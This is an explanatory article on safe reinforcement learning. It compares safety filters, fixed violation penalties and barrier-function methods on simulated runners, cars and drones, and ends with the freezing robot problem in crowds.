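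Wagener and colleagues wanted an agent that would remain safe without its safety filter. During training, whenever the agent proposed an action that was clearly more dangerous than following a backup policy, the filter switched to that policy to keep the machine safe. The training data, however, recorded the episode as ending at that moment with a penalty. The agent could earn no reward after an intervention, so it had a reason to avoid triggering one.

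They varied this penalty for the simulated runner HalfCheetah, which earned points for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. Larger penalties made the finished agent safer when it ran without the filter, but lowered its return. Agents with larger penalties also learned to be safe sooner. Sweeps of ordinary violation penalties usually show the same trade-off between safety and return, and in 2021 it also appeared in this system, which already had a filter.

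The penalty needed depended on how far ahead the filter predicted. With a filter that planned 16 steps ahead, any penalty above zero was enough for the agent to learn to be safe. With one that predicted only the next step, the penalty had to be relatively large. In the main experiments, the one-step filter prevented every violation during training, but agents trained with it were consistently unsafe once it was removed.

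Wagener and colleagues explain this with a simple example. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point by entering a dead end, where T steps later every available action triggers the filter. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty deters the agent only if it is larger than

1 / 0.99^T

| Steps until the filter intervenes | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 152 |

No fixed penalty is large enough for every dead end, because the delay can always be longer. A filter that looks further ahead can intervene at the entrance, while the agent still has an acceptable alternative. The agent then loses nothing by choosing it, so even a small penalty is enough.

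### Did the fixed penalties get a fair chance?

Researchers know their own method best and have more reason to tune it than to tune competing methods. Yun and colleagues reduced this advantage by giving every method the same tasks, seeds and starting positions and, where possible, the same network sizes and learning settings. But those settings came from PS2-RL and may not suit the other methods. The researchers also tried six strictness values for CBF-RL's filter and two weights for its safety reward, but only two values for the fixed penalty. CBF-RL still had the largest errors of all the fully safe methods, so the amount of tuning can't explain the whole ranking.

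Testing only two penalty weights, one a thousand times the other, doesn't show how a well-chosen weight would perform. The car gives up at most 7.6 points per step by staying in the lane, so a penalty of about 8 should already make deliberate violations lower its score. A penalty of 1,000 is more than 100 times as large.

The car's indifference point shows why such a large penalty could have made it timid. A car that drives straight down the middle loses about 48 points per step for its sideways error, while one that follows the line as closely as the lane allows loses about 2. Following the line therefore scores higher only if

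penalty × share of unsafe steps < 46

With a penalty of 1,000, a car that is outside the safe area in more than 4.6% of its steps would score higher by ignoring the line. With a penalty of 10, it would score higher by following the line even if every step were unsafe. By this calculation, which counts only sideways errors and penalties, a penalty of 10 satisfies both thresholds.

Nobody has published a test of that weight on this task, and it might not produce a completely safe agent. A car that drives along the edge of the lane can cross it by accident, and a single unsafe step makes the whole episode unsafe. A penalty of 10 would reduce the agent's reward only slightly for each such step. An intermediate weight would probably have narrowed the accuracy gap between the fixed penalty and PS2-RL, as the best violation penalty did in the figure-of-eight experiment, but it would not have guaranteed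 safety.

### When a hard limit stops the machine

CBF-RL was safe in every episode on both tasks but did almost nothing useful on either. Its car had a sideways error of 1.75 metres, almost the same as the 1.77 metres for a car that ignored the line. Its drone was typically 3.71 metres from where it should have been, while a drone that hovered at its starting point would have been only about 2.1 metres off. Yun and colleagues attribute the car's result to an unnecessarily small permitted set, and the drone's to a formula that could correct the thrust but not the rotation needed to turn away from the ceiling.

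Crowds can bring a robot with a hard limit to a complete stop, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. Suppose a delivery robot must keep half a metre away from people and its filter checks each move 2 seconds ahead. If the filter is set to allow for a pedestrian walking in any direction at 1 metre per second, each person blocks a circle with a radius of 2.5 metres. One person in the middle of a pavement 5 metres wide then blocks the whole width. The filter rejects every way forward, and the robot stands still until the pavement clears.

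A robot that stands still because of a heavy penalty will move if the reward for a delivery is large enough. A filter doesn't take reward into account, so neither a larger reward nor more training would get the robot past the pedestrian, and a developer has to fix the problem another way.

The designers would have to reduce the distance that they assume pedestrians might stray from their expected path. If they set it to half a metre, each person would block a radius of only 1 metre, and the robot would have 1.5 metres of free pavement on either side. But the filter would then permit a collision with anyone who strayed further. The assumed distance has to be large enough to prevent collisions and small enough to let the robot pass, so the designers face much the same choice as with a penalty weight.
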